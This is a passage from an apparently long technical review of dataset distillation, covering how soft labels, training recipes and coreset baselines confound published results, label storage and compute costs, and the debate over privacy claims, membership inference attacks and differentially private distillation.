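3. Give all three sets the same labels and augmentation. Run the comparison with hard labels, and again with soft labels from the same teacher if people will use the set that way.
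4. Train several freshly initialized networks on each set, and search for the best learning rate separately for each set.
5. Repeat with network designs that played no part in making the set.
6. Train the same networks on the full data for the same number of steps.
7. Report the average, the spread and the hours it took to build each set.

The spread should include random variation from both making the set and training on it, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' gradient-matching tests. Training three networks on one distilled set, as is common on ImageNet-1K, measures only the variation from training.

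Distillation looks better when it is compared with a weak coreset. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression*, ranked the ImageNet-1K photographs by EL2N, which measures how far a network's predictions are from the true label during training. With hard labels and an average of 10 images per class, random images gave 4.6% accuracy. The hardest 10 images in each class gave 1.4%, and the easiest 10 in each class gave 12.2%. The easiest images in the whole dataset gave only 0.2%, because that selection left out whole classes. At this size, a strong coreset takes the same number of easy images from each class.

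Differences between distillation methods show up more clearly when the student network has a different architecture from the network that supplied the labels. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods at 50 images per class, using labels from a ResNet-18. ResNet-18 students scored between 55.2% and 60.4%. Students using ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, scored between 53.4% and 63.7%, a range about twice as wide.

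### How labels confound the comparison

A soft label comes from a teacher trained on the full data, so it adds information that the distilled images may lack. *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) measured this effect without distilling any images. A ResNet-18 trained on 50 random ImageNet-1K training photographs per class reached 20.4% accuracy with hard labels, 47.9% with one soft label per image, and 54.3% with a new soft label for every random crop, which is how SRe2L labels its images. SRe2L's own synthetic images reached 46.8%.

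The random photographs scored slightly higher than SRe2L at 200 images per class (57.7% against 57.0%) but lower at one image per class (1.6% against 2.9%). SRe2L's scores come from the paper that introduced it, so the training recipes may not match exactly. But Xiao and colleagues trained on both kinds of image with one recipe, and random photographs also scored 4.6 points higher at 50 images per class.

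Qin and colleagues also tested which part of a soft label matters by swapping the probability of one class in each label with that of the least likely class and retraining. Accuracy fell mainly when the swapped class was among the top few, so the useful part of a soft label is the information about which classes resemble the image. When there are few images per class, the best teacher is one that stopped training early. For one image per class on Tiny ImageNet, the best teacher had trained for 11 epochs, and its top guess for a photograph of a German shepherd was "bison", with a probability of 2%. Such a label presumably helps because it groups the dog with large furry animals, which is about as much as a student with one image per class can learn.

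With enough soft labels, the choice of images hardly matters. In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tested the same sets with three kinds of label. The figures below are for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1K at 50 images per class.

| Training images | Hard labels | One soft label per image | A soft label per crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L | 9.8% | 27.6% | 52.6% |
| D4M | 21.6% | 44.3% | 58.1% |
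| RDED | 38.5% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Random real images | 28.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% |
| Coreset (EL2N, best difficulty) | 38.1% | 48.8% | 59.2% |

The gap between the best and worst rows is 29 points with hard labels and 7 points with a label per crop. Dey and colleagues explain this with the EL2N score. With hard labels, an image's influence on training is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|p-y\|$$

where $p$ is the network's prediction, $y$ is the hard label and the average runs over training. With soft labels, they show, the teacher's probabilities $q$ take the place of $y$, apart from a constant factor. Suppose a photograph of a dog on a sofa carries the label "sofa", and the student gives each class 0.5. The distance to the hard label is 0.71, so this awkward picture pulls hard on the weights. If the teacher gives the dog 0.6 and the sofa 0.4, the distance is 0.14. Soft labels calm the difficult images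 down, and Dey and colleagues found that the scores of nearly all images then bunch together. Picking good images can't help much if they all have about the same influence.

Xiao and colleagues and the benchmark *DD-Ranking* (2025) both report that a network scores well above chance even when trained on images of pure noise labelled by a teacher. Soft-label accuracy is still a fair measure for someone who will train with soft labels, but it has to be reported alongside the accuracy from random images labelled the same way.

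Labels that a method learns together with its images are harder to judge. DATM, the trajectory method that reached full-data accuracy on small images, learns its labels this way. On Tiny ImageNet at 50 images per class, *DD-Ranking* reports that DATM beats random images by 15.1 points. When Dey and colleagues used a teacher's labels for both DATM's images and the random images, the lead was 0.5 points (37.4% against 36.9%). Guo and colleagues, who introduced DATM, reported 39.7% with the learned labels. DATM may therefore have a real advantage of perhaps three points, and the other twelve probably depend on how well the tester labelled the random images.

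### Recipes that differ more than the methods

*DD-Ranking* lists the evaluation settings of thirteen methods. The older methods train for 1,000 epochs with hard labels and batches of 256. SRe2L trains for 300 epochs with batches of 1,024, RDED uses batches of 100 and gentler cropping, and EDC adds several teachers and a different loss. On ImageNet-1K at 10 images per class, removing the augmentation cut EDC's accuracy from 48.6% to 12.5% and RDED's from 42.0% to 15.3%.

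Zhong and colleagues tested eight methods with a single recipe: one ResNet-18 teacher, 400 epochs, batches of 50 and the same augmentation. The published accuracies at 10 images per class ranged from 21.3% to 48.6%, a spread of 27.3 points. Under the common recipe, the spread was 6.7 points, and the same SRe2L images went from 21.3% to 40.2%. Random photographs scored 45.8%, about a point behind the best method. At 50 images per class they beat all eight methods, scoring 61.8% against 60.4% for the best of them. Distilled sets still led on ImageWoof, a collection of dog breeds, where RDED scored 46.5% and random photographs 36.5% at 10 images per class. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because randomly chosen photographs of similar breeds are often ambiguous.

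The baseline accuracy also depends on the training recipe. The table gives accuracies from five benchmarks for a ResNet-18 trained on random ImageNet-1K photographs. The soft-label columns use a new label for every crop.

| Benchmark | Hard, 10 IPC | Hard, 50 IPC | Soft, 10 IPC | Soft, 50 IPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 3.9% | 20.4% | 25.8% | 54.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 4.6% | 20.6% | 35.8% | 57.2% |
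| Dey and colleagues | 5.1% | 28.5% | 28.8% | 58.1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 6.1% | 25.8% | 45.8% | 61.8% |
| Mittal and colleagues | 9.3% | 39.2% | 44.6% | 60.6% |

With the same kind of photographs and the same network, scores at 10 images per class with soft labels ranged from 25.8% to 45.8%. That 20-point range is larger than the gap any single benchmark found between two methods at that setting. A new distilled set that scores 40% would look strong beside the first row and weak beside the fourth, so researchers should not copy baselines from older papers.

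*DD-Ranking* proposes two numbers that are less sensitive to the recipe. Hard label recovery (HLR) is the full-data accuracy minus the distilled set's accuracy, both with hard labels, so lower is better. Improvement over random (IOR) is the distilled set's accuracy minus that of random images trained with the method's own labels, loss and augmentation, after a fresh search for the learning rate. A combined score weights them equally:

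$$\alpha=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{IOR}-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{HLR},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{e^{\alpha}-e^{-1}}{e-e^{-1}}$$

For trajectory matching on CIFAR-10 at 10 images per class, HLR is 23.7 points and IOR is 30.9, which gives $\alpha=0.036$ and a score of 28.4%. The exponential compresses the scores into a narrow range. A set with $\alpha=0$ scores 26.9%, and nearly every published score lies between 14% and 30%, so the two components are more informative than the score.

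The method families differ sharply on these components. On CIFAR-10, trajectory matching beats random images by 20 to 31 points, depending on the budget. On ImageNet-1K, the benchmark covers seven methods at three budgets, and 20 of the 21 results are worse than random images. The exception is RDED at one image per class, which beats random images by 1.6 points.

### Distilled sets against coresets on ImageNet-1K

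Random images are a weak baseline, so Mittal and colleagues (June 2026) compared seven recent distillation methods with four ways of choosing real images. Three of the methods (VLCP, D3HR and Minimax) fine-tune an image generator. Another three (MGD3, ManifoldGD and plain sampling from the diffusion transformer DiT) sample from a pretrained one. The seventh, FADRM+, optimizes pixels against classifiers.

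The four selection methods were:

- Random choice within each class.
- Clustering, which groups each class's images by their features from DINO, a pretrained vision model, and scores each image by its distance to the nearest cluster centre.
- AUM, which trains a ResNet-18 on the full data for 60 epochs and records how far the score of the correct class is above the best wrong one, averaged over the epochs. A low average marks a hard or mislabelled image.
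- Concepts, which records the same margin for a small linear classifier on top of a frozen model, using similarities to text descriptions of each class.

For the last three, the team discarded the hardest images in each class, sorted the rest into bands by difficulty and drew equally from each band.

They then trained networks on every set under three label protocols: hard labels, soft labels from one ResNet-18 teacher, and soft labels from four different teachers combined with the hard label. They trained three networks for each result. These are the ResNet-18 accuracies on ImageNet-1K:

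| Labels | IPC | Random images | Worst distilled set | Best distilled set | Best coreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10 | 9.3% | 9.6% | 15.6% | 18.9% |
| Hard | 50 | 39.2% | 18.6% | 39.3% | 43.5% |
| One teacher | 10 | 44.6% | 41.8% | 46.0% | 46.9% |
| One teacher | 50 | 60.6% | 58.5% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| Four teachers | 10 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 51.2% | 51.4% |
| Four teachers | 50 | 60.5% | 56.6% | 59.8% | 60.7% |

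With hard labels, the best coreset leads by 3 to 4 points. With soft labels, the lead is a point or less, and at 50 images per class random photographs do slightly better than the best distilled set. FADRM+ used several teachers to reach the 50.0% reported earlier, and random photographs reach 50.8% with several teachers. In the one-teacher test, Mittal and colleagues also tried three distilled sets on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin, and the AUM coreset beat them.

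Some choices in the study favour the coresets. Mittal and colleagues chose what share of hard images to discard using the same hard-label test that they used for the comparison, and this share matters a lot at small budgets. At 10 images per class, AUM's accuracy ranged from 10.1% when they discarded a tenth of the images to 18.4% when they discarded nine tenths. The best distilled set reached 15.6%, which beats AUM when half of the images or fewer are discarded. At 50 images per class, AUM's accuracy ranged from 40.4% to 43.5%, always above the best distilled set, so its advantage there doesn't depend on the tuning.

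With hard labels, coresets also beat distilled sets on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, but the team took some of those distilled sets from sets made for all 1,000 classes. The team also developed the Concepts method, though the best hard-label coreset on ImageNet-1K came from AUM, a 2020 method. The teams behind the seven distillation methods do not appear to have published a reply.

Results on the other benchmarks are mostly similar. Xiao and colleagues found that, with soft labels, most distilled sets scored lower than random images, which scored lower than coresets. At 10 images per class, the best distilled set, RDED, scored 38.4%, compared with 35.8% for random images and 41.5% for an AUM coreset.

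Dey and colleagues found that one distilled set, again RDED, is competitive with coresets when trained with hard labels. It scored 14.3% at 10 images per class, against 12.2% for the best coreset, and matched the best coreset at 50, but fell behind at 100 (44.4% against 47.2%). They improved RDED by taking its crops only from photographs of suitable difficulty, which gave 15.3%, 41.7% and 46.3% at 10, 50 and 100 images per class. Because RDED's images are crops of real photographs, its success is little evidence for the value of synthetic pixels.

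### Where distilled sets still win

On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, Mittal and colleagues found that distilled sets beat coresets in several tests at 10 images per class. With hard labels and a small ten-layer ResNet, ManifoldGD scored 63.2% and the best coreset 60.7%. With four teachers and a ResNet-18, the figures were 67.1% and 65.9%. At 50 images per class, with hard labels and the small ResNet, a clustering coreset did better, scoring 81.0% against 77.8% for the best distilled set. On ImageNet-1K, with one teacher and five images per class, the distilled set from FADRM+ scored 34.2% and the AUM coreset 32.1%.

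On small images, the older distillation methods beat the older coresets by a wide margin. At 10 images per class on CIFAR-10, trajectory matching reached 65.3% accuracy and herding 31.6%. Herding was tested without augmentation, but Kim and colleagues got only 37.2% from random images with augmentation. Soft labels from a teacher don't close the gap either. Qin and colleagues used them with random CIFAR-10 images and got 46.3%, 19 points below trajectory matching with hard labels and 23 below Feng and colleagues' random-window unrolling.

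These results are compatible with the ImageNet-1K results because the two sets of results come from different methods. Trajectory matching and unrolling, which are too computationally demanding for full-size ImageNet-1K, adjust each pixel according to what a network learns from it. The methods that can run at that size are designed to produce images that a classifier recognizes, or that look realistic and varied, and their objectives don't measure what a student learns from the images. These methods also do worse than random photographs on small images. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at 50 images per class, random photographs with soft labels scored 66.4% and the best of the scalable methods scored 64.8%.

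Trajectory matching does best when tested on the ConvNet that produced its images, and it doesn't seem to work when a larger network produces them. Dey and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to compute the matching loss for many different subsets of Tiny ImageNet. Networks trained on these subsets varied widely in accuracy, but the loss was always about 0.999. A student whose weights never change would score almost the same, so the loss gave the optimizer almost no guidance. When they ran DATM with a ResNet-18 for 10,000 rounds, neither the loss nor the accuracy changed much.

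Labels account for part of the difference on medium-sized images. On Tiny ImageNet with the ConvNet at 10 images per class, trajectory matching scored 20.1% with hard labels, K-Center selection 11.4% and random images 6.9%. With one teacher label per image, trajectory matching and random images both scored 26.1%, and K-Center selection scored 27.1%. Distilled pixels therefore have the largest advantage when the images are small, the budget is tiny, the labels are hard and the test network is the one used in distillation.

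### How much space the labels take

The earlier calculation for SRe2L gave 30 GB of labels on ImageNet-1K at 50 images per class, with two bytes per number. Label storage grows in proportion to the number of images, epochs and classes. *Are Large-scale Soft Labels Necessary for Large-scale Dataset Distillation?* (2024) measured 28.3 GB, slightly more than 30 GB converted to binary gigabytes. The images took 0.75 GB. *SCORE* (2025) gives 56 GB for the labels, which is consistent with four bytes per number. On ImageNet-21K, which has many more classes, the labels take about 200 times as much space as the images.

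A distilled set with its labels can take more storage than the full original dataset with its images shrunk. Xiao and colleagues found that 10,000 real photographs, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, take 118 MB. At that rate, all 1.28 million would take about 15 GB, roughly half the size of the distilled set with its labels. At 200 images per class, the labels alone take 113 GB, nearly as much as the whole dataset at its original resolution.

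Compressing the soft labels saves storage. *Soft Label Pruning and Quantization for Large-Scale Dataset Distillation* (Xiao and He, 2026) stores fewer labels, uses each one in several epochs at different degrees of smoothing, and keeps only the largest scores in each. This makes the labels 78 times smaller, or about 0.4 GB at 50 images per class, which is less than the images. *Vector-Quantized Soft Label Compression for Dataset Distillation* (2026) replaces each label with entries from a learned codebook, which reduces label storage by a factor of 10 to 200. Cruder compression lowers accuracy. Xiao and colleagues report 14.1% for SRe2L at 10 images per class with a thirtieth of its labels, whereas their own hard-label method, which packs easy real photographs four to an image, reaches 25.6%.

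The user could also store the teacher and compute the labels during training. A ResNet-18 teacher has 11.7 million weights and takes up about 47 MB. But the teacher is already a better classifier than a ResNet-18 trained on 50 images per class, so the set is useful only for training some other network.

### How many training runs repay one distillation

Let $D$ be the hours it takes to build the set, $s$ the hours for one training run on it, and $F$ the hours it takes to reach the same accuracy on the full data. Distillation saves time overall after more than

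$$n^{*}=\frac{D}{F-s}$$

runs. Mittal and colleagues measured $D$ on one A100 GPU, leaving out the pretrained generators and teachers that anyone can download. Their AUM coreset took 6 hours, nearly all of it for 60 epochs of ResNet-18 training, so an epoch takes about 0.1 hours and an ordinary 90-epoch run about 9. Training for 300 epochs on 50 images per class is as much work as 12 epochs on the full data, or 1.2 hours. If $F$ is 9 hours, each run saves 7.8.

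| Set | Hours to build, 10 IPC | Hours to build, 50 IPC | Runs to repay, 50 IPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManifoldGD | 12.8 | 51.7 | 7 |
| MGD3 | 11.8 | 50.7 | 7 |
| FADRM+ | 2.5 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Plain DiT samples | 1.4 | 7.0 | 1 |
| AUM coreset | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Concepts coreset | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Clustering coreset | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

The last column makes distillation look better than it is, because a 90-epoch run gives a much better network than any of these sets does. The formula needs the time to reach the *same* accuracy on the full data. Dey and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet-1K with as much compute as each small set used. With the compute used for 10, 50 and 100 images per class, the full data gave accuracies of 41.9%, 62.5% and 65.9%. The best small set of any kind, with a soft label for every crop, gave 35.6%, 59.2% and 63.3%. Here $F$ is no larger than $s$, so the denominator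 is zero or negative, and no number of runs makes up for the time spent on distillation. Someone who can read the full dataset and wants a mediocre classifier with little compute is better off training on it briefly.

The comparison changes when the full data are unavailable because they don't fit on the device, take too long to load or may not leave their owner. The alternative is then a coreset of the same size. Training on either set takes the same time, so the number of runs doesn't affect the comparison. A distilled set must instead give higher accuracy, take less time to build or be needed because real images can't be shared. At 10 images per class, plain DiT samples and FADRM+ take less time to build than an AUM coreset. At 50, every coreset in the table takes less time to build than any distilled set.

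### Warning signs

- The distilled set has soft labels and the random images or coresets have hard ones.
- The baseline accuracies come from an earlier paper with a different batch size, optimizer or cropping rule.
- The only coresets are herding and K-Center, or a selection of the hardest images.
- The paper states the budget in images per class and leaves out the size of the labels.
- Every test uses the network that made the set.
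- The claimed gain is under a point, and the spread comes from a few networks trained on one copy of the set.
- The construction time leaves out a teacher or generator that a new dataset would need.
- The full-data network, presented as the ceiling, trained without the teacher that helped the small set.
- The paper claims faster training but never trains on the full data for the same number of steps.

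## Releasing a distilled set in place of private data

When real images can't leave their owner, a distilled set can be useful even if it trains less accurate models than a coreset, which contains real images. A hospital could publish a few hundred synthetic images that don't resemble any patient's, and others could train diagnostic models on them without seeing any patient records. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) describes shops and city agencies that send camera images to a cloud server for training. If they sent a distilled set instead, the server's operator would not receive the raw images.

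Looking unlike the private data gives a synthetic image only weak privacy protection. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, found a synthetic image that looked nothing like a certain private photograph (a similarity score of 0.17, where 1 means identical), yet a network trained on the private data gave almost identical outputs for the two (a correlation of nearly 0.999). Resistance to attacks is better evidence of privacy, but only against the attacks tried. A mathematical guarantee limits what an attacker can learn by any method, including those not yet invented.

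### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, if a patient's scan was in a cancer clinic's training set, the patient probably went to that clinic.

The simplest attack uses the network's loss. Suppose the network gives the right label a probability of 0.99 for scans it trained on and about 0.80 for new ones. An attacker who holds Anna's scan and sees 0.99 concludes that the scan was in the training data.

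The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, is stronger because it estimates what level of confidence is normal for each record. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, half of them with Anna's scan and half without, and measures each model's confidence on the scan. Suppose the models trained on her scan average 4 on a log-odds scale, the others average 1, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the real model scores 3.5, that score is about 20 times as likely if her scan was in the training data than if it wasn't.

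Researchers often report an attack's advantage, which is twice the amount by which its success rate exceeds 50%. This average can hide serious harm. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attack that identifies ten members with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an advantage of only half a percentage point, but it has exposed ten people. Security researchers therefore prefer to measure the share of members an attack identifies when it mislabels only one non-member in 1,000 as a member. Random guessing identifies 0.1% of members at that error rate.

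### Differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two runs of an algorithm, one on data that include a person's record and one on the same data without it. The outputs must be almost equally likely in both cases. In the form that Zheng, Dasu and colleagues (2025) use in *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation*, a randomized algorithm $A$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

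$$\Pr[A(B)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(B')\in O]+\delta$$

for any two datasets $B$ and $B'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible outputs. A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often $10^{-5}$.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that Anna's scan was in the data. If we ignore $\delta$, seeing the output can raise the outsider's estimate to at most 73% for $\epsilon=1$, 88% for $\epsilon=2$ and 99.97% for $\epsilon=8$. The formula also limits membership inference. With $\epsilon=1$, an attack that mislabels one non-member in 1,000 as a member can correctly identify at most about 0.27% of members.

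The guarantee covers one record, but a patient may have several. If Anna has ten scans in the data and $\epsilon$ is 1 per scan, the guarantee for her as a person weakens to $\epsilon=10$.

Anything computed from a differentially private output keeps the same guarantee, as long as the computation does not use the private data again. This property, called post-processing, makes differential privacy attractive for distillation. After a hospital publishes a differentially private distilled set, other people can train any number of networks on it with no further privacy loss for the patients.

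### "Privacy for free"

Dong and colleagues argued that distillation already provides much of this protection without added noise, and their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Their theory concerns distribution matching, which makes the average features of the synthetic images equal those of the real ones. If the features are a linear function of the pixels, the best synthetic images have a simple form. Each starting image $s_i$ becomes

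$$s_i^{*}=s_i-\bar s+\bar x$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of the starting images and $\bar x$ the average of the real ones.

Removing one of $N$ real images moves their average $\bar x$ by at most $2B/N$, where $B$ is the largest norm of any image. All $M$ synthetic images move by the same amount. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement, the total loss on the synthetic set changes by at most $2LBM/N$. Dong and colleagues assume that training produces weights with a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{total loss}}$, so removing the record changes the distribution of trained weights by an amount of order $M/N$. For 50 synthetic images made from 5,000 real ones, $M/N$ is 1%. The proof does not cover records used as starting images.

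To test this, they split FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity faces into members and non-members, distilled the members, and attacked networks trained on the result. The attack's success depended heavily on the starting images. On CIFAR-10, with distribution matching and a distilled set 1% the size of the data, the attack had an advantage of 64.2% on the real images used to start distillation. When distillation started from noise, the advantage on members in general was 1.06% ± 1.20. LiRA did no better than chance, even with 256 shadow models. On FashionMNIST, a network trained on the noise-started set reached 85.1% accuracy, compared with 55.1% for one trained on images from a differentially private generator at $\epsilon=2$.

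FRePo, the method that solves for the last layer exactly, also did well in such tests. Its developers distilled 10,000 MNIST digits into 500 images and ran five standard attacks on networks trained on them. They scored each attack by the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The scores were between 0.51 and 0.53, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for a network trained on all 10,000 digits. Accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.5%.

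In Dong and colleagues' experiments, however, networks trained on images from an ordinary image generator, with no privacy protection, also gave the attacker an advantage of about zero. The attacks examined only the trained network, so they don't establish whether a hospital can safely publish a distilled set, which would give the attacker the images as well. Dong and colleagues noted that the generator's images could still reveal who was in its training data.

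### The 2022 rebuttal

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, replied that the evidence showed no privacy gain over publishing a random 1% of the data. Dong and colleagues had reported an attack advantage of 92.8% for that baseline, but had measured it only on the few hundred images the baseline network trained on and an equal number of non-members. They had tested distribution matching from noise on all members and all non-members.

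Carlini and colleagues ran the same test on the baseline, using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, half of them members. The attacker can recognize the 1% of members that the network trained on but learns nothing about the other 99%. The attacker's advantage was 1.6%, so the 1.06% for distribution matching was not a significant improvement. A hospital that published 1% of its patients' scans would also score about 1.6%, so a score near 1% is no evidence of privacy. The FRePo tests have the same weakness, since a network trained on 500 real digits scored between 0.50 and 0.55 even though anyone could read those digits directly.

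They also questioned whether the privacy was free. The usual way to train a network privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every step. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD.

| Method | Accuracy | Guarantee | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching, from noise | 59% | none | 1.06% ± 1.2 |
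| DP-SGD, same network | 61% | ε = 8 | 2.8% ± 0.8 |
| DP-SGD, same network, very little noise | 77% | ε above 5,000, so none in practice | 3.0% ± 1.0 |
| Two earlier DP-SGD methods | 64% and 66% | ε = 2 | under 0.8% |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD is better in every respect. This is slightly overstated, because the measured advantage for distribution matching is lower than for their own two networks, though they consider the difference within the margin of error. The earlier DP-SGD methods are more accurate than distribution matching and have a proven privacy guarantee. But DP-SGD produces a trained network, and Dong and colleagues wanted a dataset that other people could train on.

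Dong and colleagues had also reported an "empirical" $\epsilon$ of 2.30. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the share of members correctly identified and the share of non-members wrongly accused, here about 10 to 1. If the measurement is statistically sound, it gives a lower bound on the true $\epsilon$ but not an upper bound. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes about an identifiable tenth of the population and guesses at random about everyone else. It catches 55% of members and wrongly accuses 45% of non-members, so the empirical $\epsilon$ is only 0.2, although one person in ten has no protection. Dong and colleagues had acknowledged that the empirical and true values are not equivalent.

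To show the danger for rare individuals, Carlini and colleagues built two versions of CIFAR-10, one with a single image in class zero and the other with two. They distilled both versions from noise, trained networks on the results, and could always tell which version a network came from. A differentially private algorithm would have made the two hard to tell apart. When a class has one member, its average is that member, so starting from noise does not protect the only patient with a rare disease.

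The theory also had problems. In the linear case, distillation only shifts the starting images until their average matches that of the real images. If the starting images are a random sample of real ones, their average is already about right, so the patients' scans come out almost unchanged. If they are noise, the result is noise around the average, which Carlini and colleagues consider useless for training. Dong and colleagues had measured about 27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when training on such images, compared with the 22.3% that Wang and colleagues got in 2018 from plain class averages. The proof's assumption about the trained weights is itself a known differentially private mechanism, so the proof assumes much of what it is meant to show.

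### Testing the people most at risk

Zhao and Zhang focused their tests on the most exposed records. They gave 500 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, because networks tend to memorize such examples, and measured how often LiRA detected them in ResNet-18 networks trained on 1,000 distilled images per class. They tuned most methods to about 80% accuracy, since an inaccurate network can seem private simply because it has learned little.

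| Training method | Starting images | Accuracy | Members caught at 0.1% false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, no protection | – | 94.8% | 100% |
| Distribution matching | private | 84.3% | 18.0% |
| Distribution matching | noise | 72.5% | 0.24% |
| Distribution matching | similar public images | 75.0% | 0.18% |
| Gradient matching (DSA) | private | 84.4% | 17.7% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | private | 81.8% | 1.5% |
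| Trajectory matching (MTT) | similar public images | 80.4% | 0.18% |
| Trajectory matching (DATM) | private | 84.5% | 1.3% |
| DP-SGD | – | 83.3% | 0.40% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | – | 90.4% | 9.3% |

The starting images account for almost all of the leak. With distribution matching, the attack detected 88.9% of the mislabelled images that the method started from and 0.16% of the others. A set with 1,000 images per class starts from a fifth of CIFAR-10, and a fifth of 88.9% is close to the 18% in the table. Starting from noise avoids this leak but lowers accuracy by about 12 points. Gradient and trajectory matching produced sets too poor to be worth testing when they started from noise.

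DATM's low figure is partly a result of how the test works. The test caught 36% of the mislabelled images that DATM had started from, but DATM only starts from photographs that an expert classifies correctly, which would exclude most mislabelled ones.

The low score for MTT is also misleading. Zhao and Zhang placed its synthetic images next to the private photographs they had started from, and each pair was visibly the same picture. The changes made by trajectory matching kept LiRA from detecting this. Starting from similar public images removed the resemblance, but the whole process took about 40 times as long as ordinary training, while the DP-SGD run with slightly higher accuracy took less than half as long as ordinary training.

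### The 2026 attack on published sets

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, attacked the distilled set itself. Their attacker downloads the set, has no access to the real data, and does not know which method or network produced it. The attacker does have a public collection of similar images and knows the methods that people commonly use. The attack has three stages:

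1. Work out how the owner made the set. The attacker distils many sets with known methods and networks, records how the loss falls when a network trains on each, and trains a classifier to recognize the pattern. With 20 combinations to choose from, it was right more than 75% of the time in most cases.
2. Train a local network on the published set and use the outputs of all its layers to judge whether a given image was in the real data.
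3. Train an image generator, guided by the local network, to produce pictures like the private ones.

Chen and colleagues tested five trajectory-matching methods. These are their CIFAR-10 results for sets made with the ConvNet. The success rate is measured on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Accuracy of the attacker's network, 1,000 IPC | Membership success, 100 IPC | Membership success, 1,000 IPC | Members caught at 0.1% false accusations, 1,000 IPC |
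|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT | 63.9% | 77% | 82% | 19.5% |
| SeqMatch | 74.2% | 79% | 85% | 29.6% |
| FTD | 75.4% | 80% | 90% | 46.4% |
| SelMatch | 82.6% | 88% | 93% | 73.7% |
| DATM | 81.7% | 89% | 94% | 77.6% |

The sets that trained better networks leaked more. Access to the network's inner layers also helped the attacker. For SelMatch at 100 images per class, the success rate fell from 88% to 67% when the attacker used only the final outputs. The attack was weaker on harder data, with a success rate of about 75% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the same test.

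These figures are probably too high, because the images counted as members were not used in distillation. Chen and colleagues distilled 80% of the training images and used the other 20% as members. They list CINIC-10, which includes shrunken ImageNet photographs, as the public collection for CIFAR-10. If the non-members came from CINIC-10, the attack could succeed by telling the two collections apart. That would explain why it did so much better than Zhao and Zhang's attack, which identified only 0.11% of the mislabelled images that MTT had not started from. A cleaner test would take members and non-members from the same collection and count only images used in distillation as members.

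The criterion for recovering private images is even looser. An image counts as recovered if a classifier trained on the real data assigns it to the intended class, so any convincing picture of a horse passes. The attack succeeded 77% to 95% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% for a generator trained only on the public images, without guidance from the distilled set. The attack shows that a good distilled set carries a lot of information about its classes, but not that anyone has recovered a particular person's image from one.

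### Adding noise for a guarantee

To obtain a guarantee, the owner limits how much each record can contribute and adds enough noise to hide the contribution. For matching methods, the noise goes into the signal taken from the real data. Let $v_j$ be the features or gradient of real image $j$. The algorithm shortens any $v_j$ longer than a limit $K$, adds up a random batch of expected size $b$, and adds noise:

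$$\hat\mu=\frac1b\sum_j v_j\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{K}{\|v_j\|}\Big)+\text{noise}$$

With $K=1$ and a batch of 50, no image can move the average by more than 0.02. The noise has to be large compared with 0.02, and its size determines $\epsilon$. With a batch of 500, one image can move the average by at most 0.002, so a tenth of the noise gives the same $\epsilon$. Large classes are therefore easier to protect than rare ones.

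Private Set Generation (PSG) applies this to gradient matching, and NDPDC applies it to distribution matching. DP-KIP instead uses DP-SGD to update the synthetic images in the kernel method KIP. All three initialize the synthetic images from noise or in some other way that doesn't use real images. The networks that compute the features or gradients have random weights, since training them on private data would also use some of the privacy budget.

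Each access to the real data uses up some of the privacy budget. PSG and NDPDC access the data at every update of the synthetic images, so a long optimization needs more noise at each step. Dosser, a method by Zheng and colleagues, separates data access from optimization. It collects 10,000 noisy averages, together with the random networks that produced them, and then reuses them for 200,000 updates. These updates only post-process the noisy averages, so they use no more of the privacy budget. On CIFAR-10 at 10 images per class and $\epsilon=1$, this raised accuracy from 41.7% to 47.7%.

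Noise enters all 2,048 of the ConvNet's features equally, including uninformative ones. Dosser therefore also uses images from a public generator to find the 500 directions in which the features vary most. Keeping only those directions brought accuracy to 50.6%.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-GENG*, split the budget between three tasks. A differentially private generator makes realistic images, which serve as starting images and as training data for the feature networks. Noisy feature matching then adjusts the synthetic images towards the real data. Finally, a classifier tuned with DP-SGD keeps each image within its class. The costs add like the sides of a right-angled triangle. At $\epsilon=10$ the three tasks had privacy parameters of 0.27, 1.48 and 1.30, and

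$$\sqrt{0.27^2+1.48^2+1.30^2}\approx 2.0$$

which corresponds to $\epsilon=10$ under their accounting. The generator needs little of the budget because it learned to draw from public images first.

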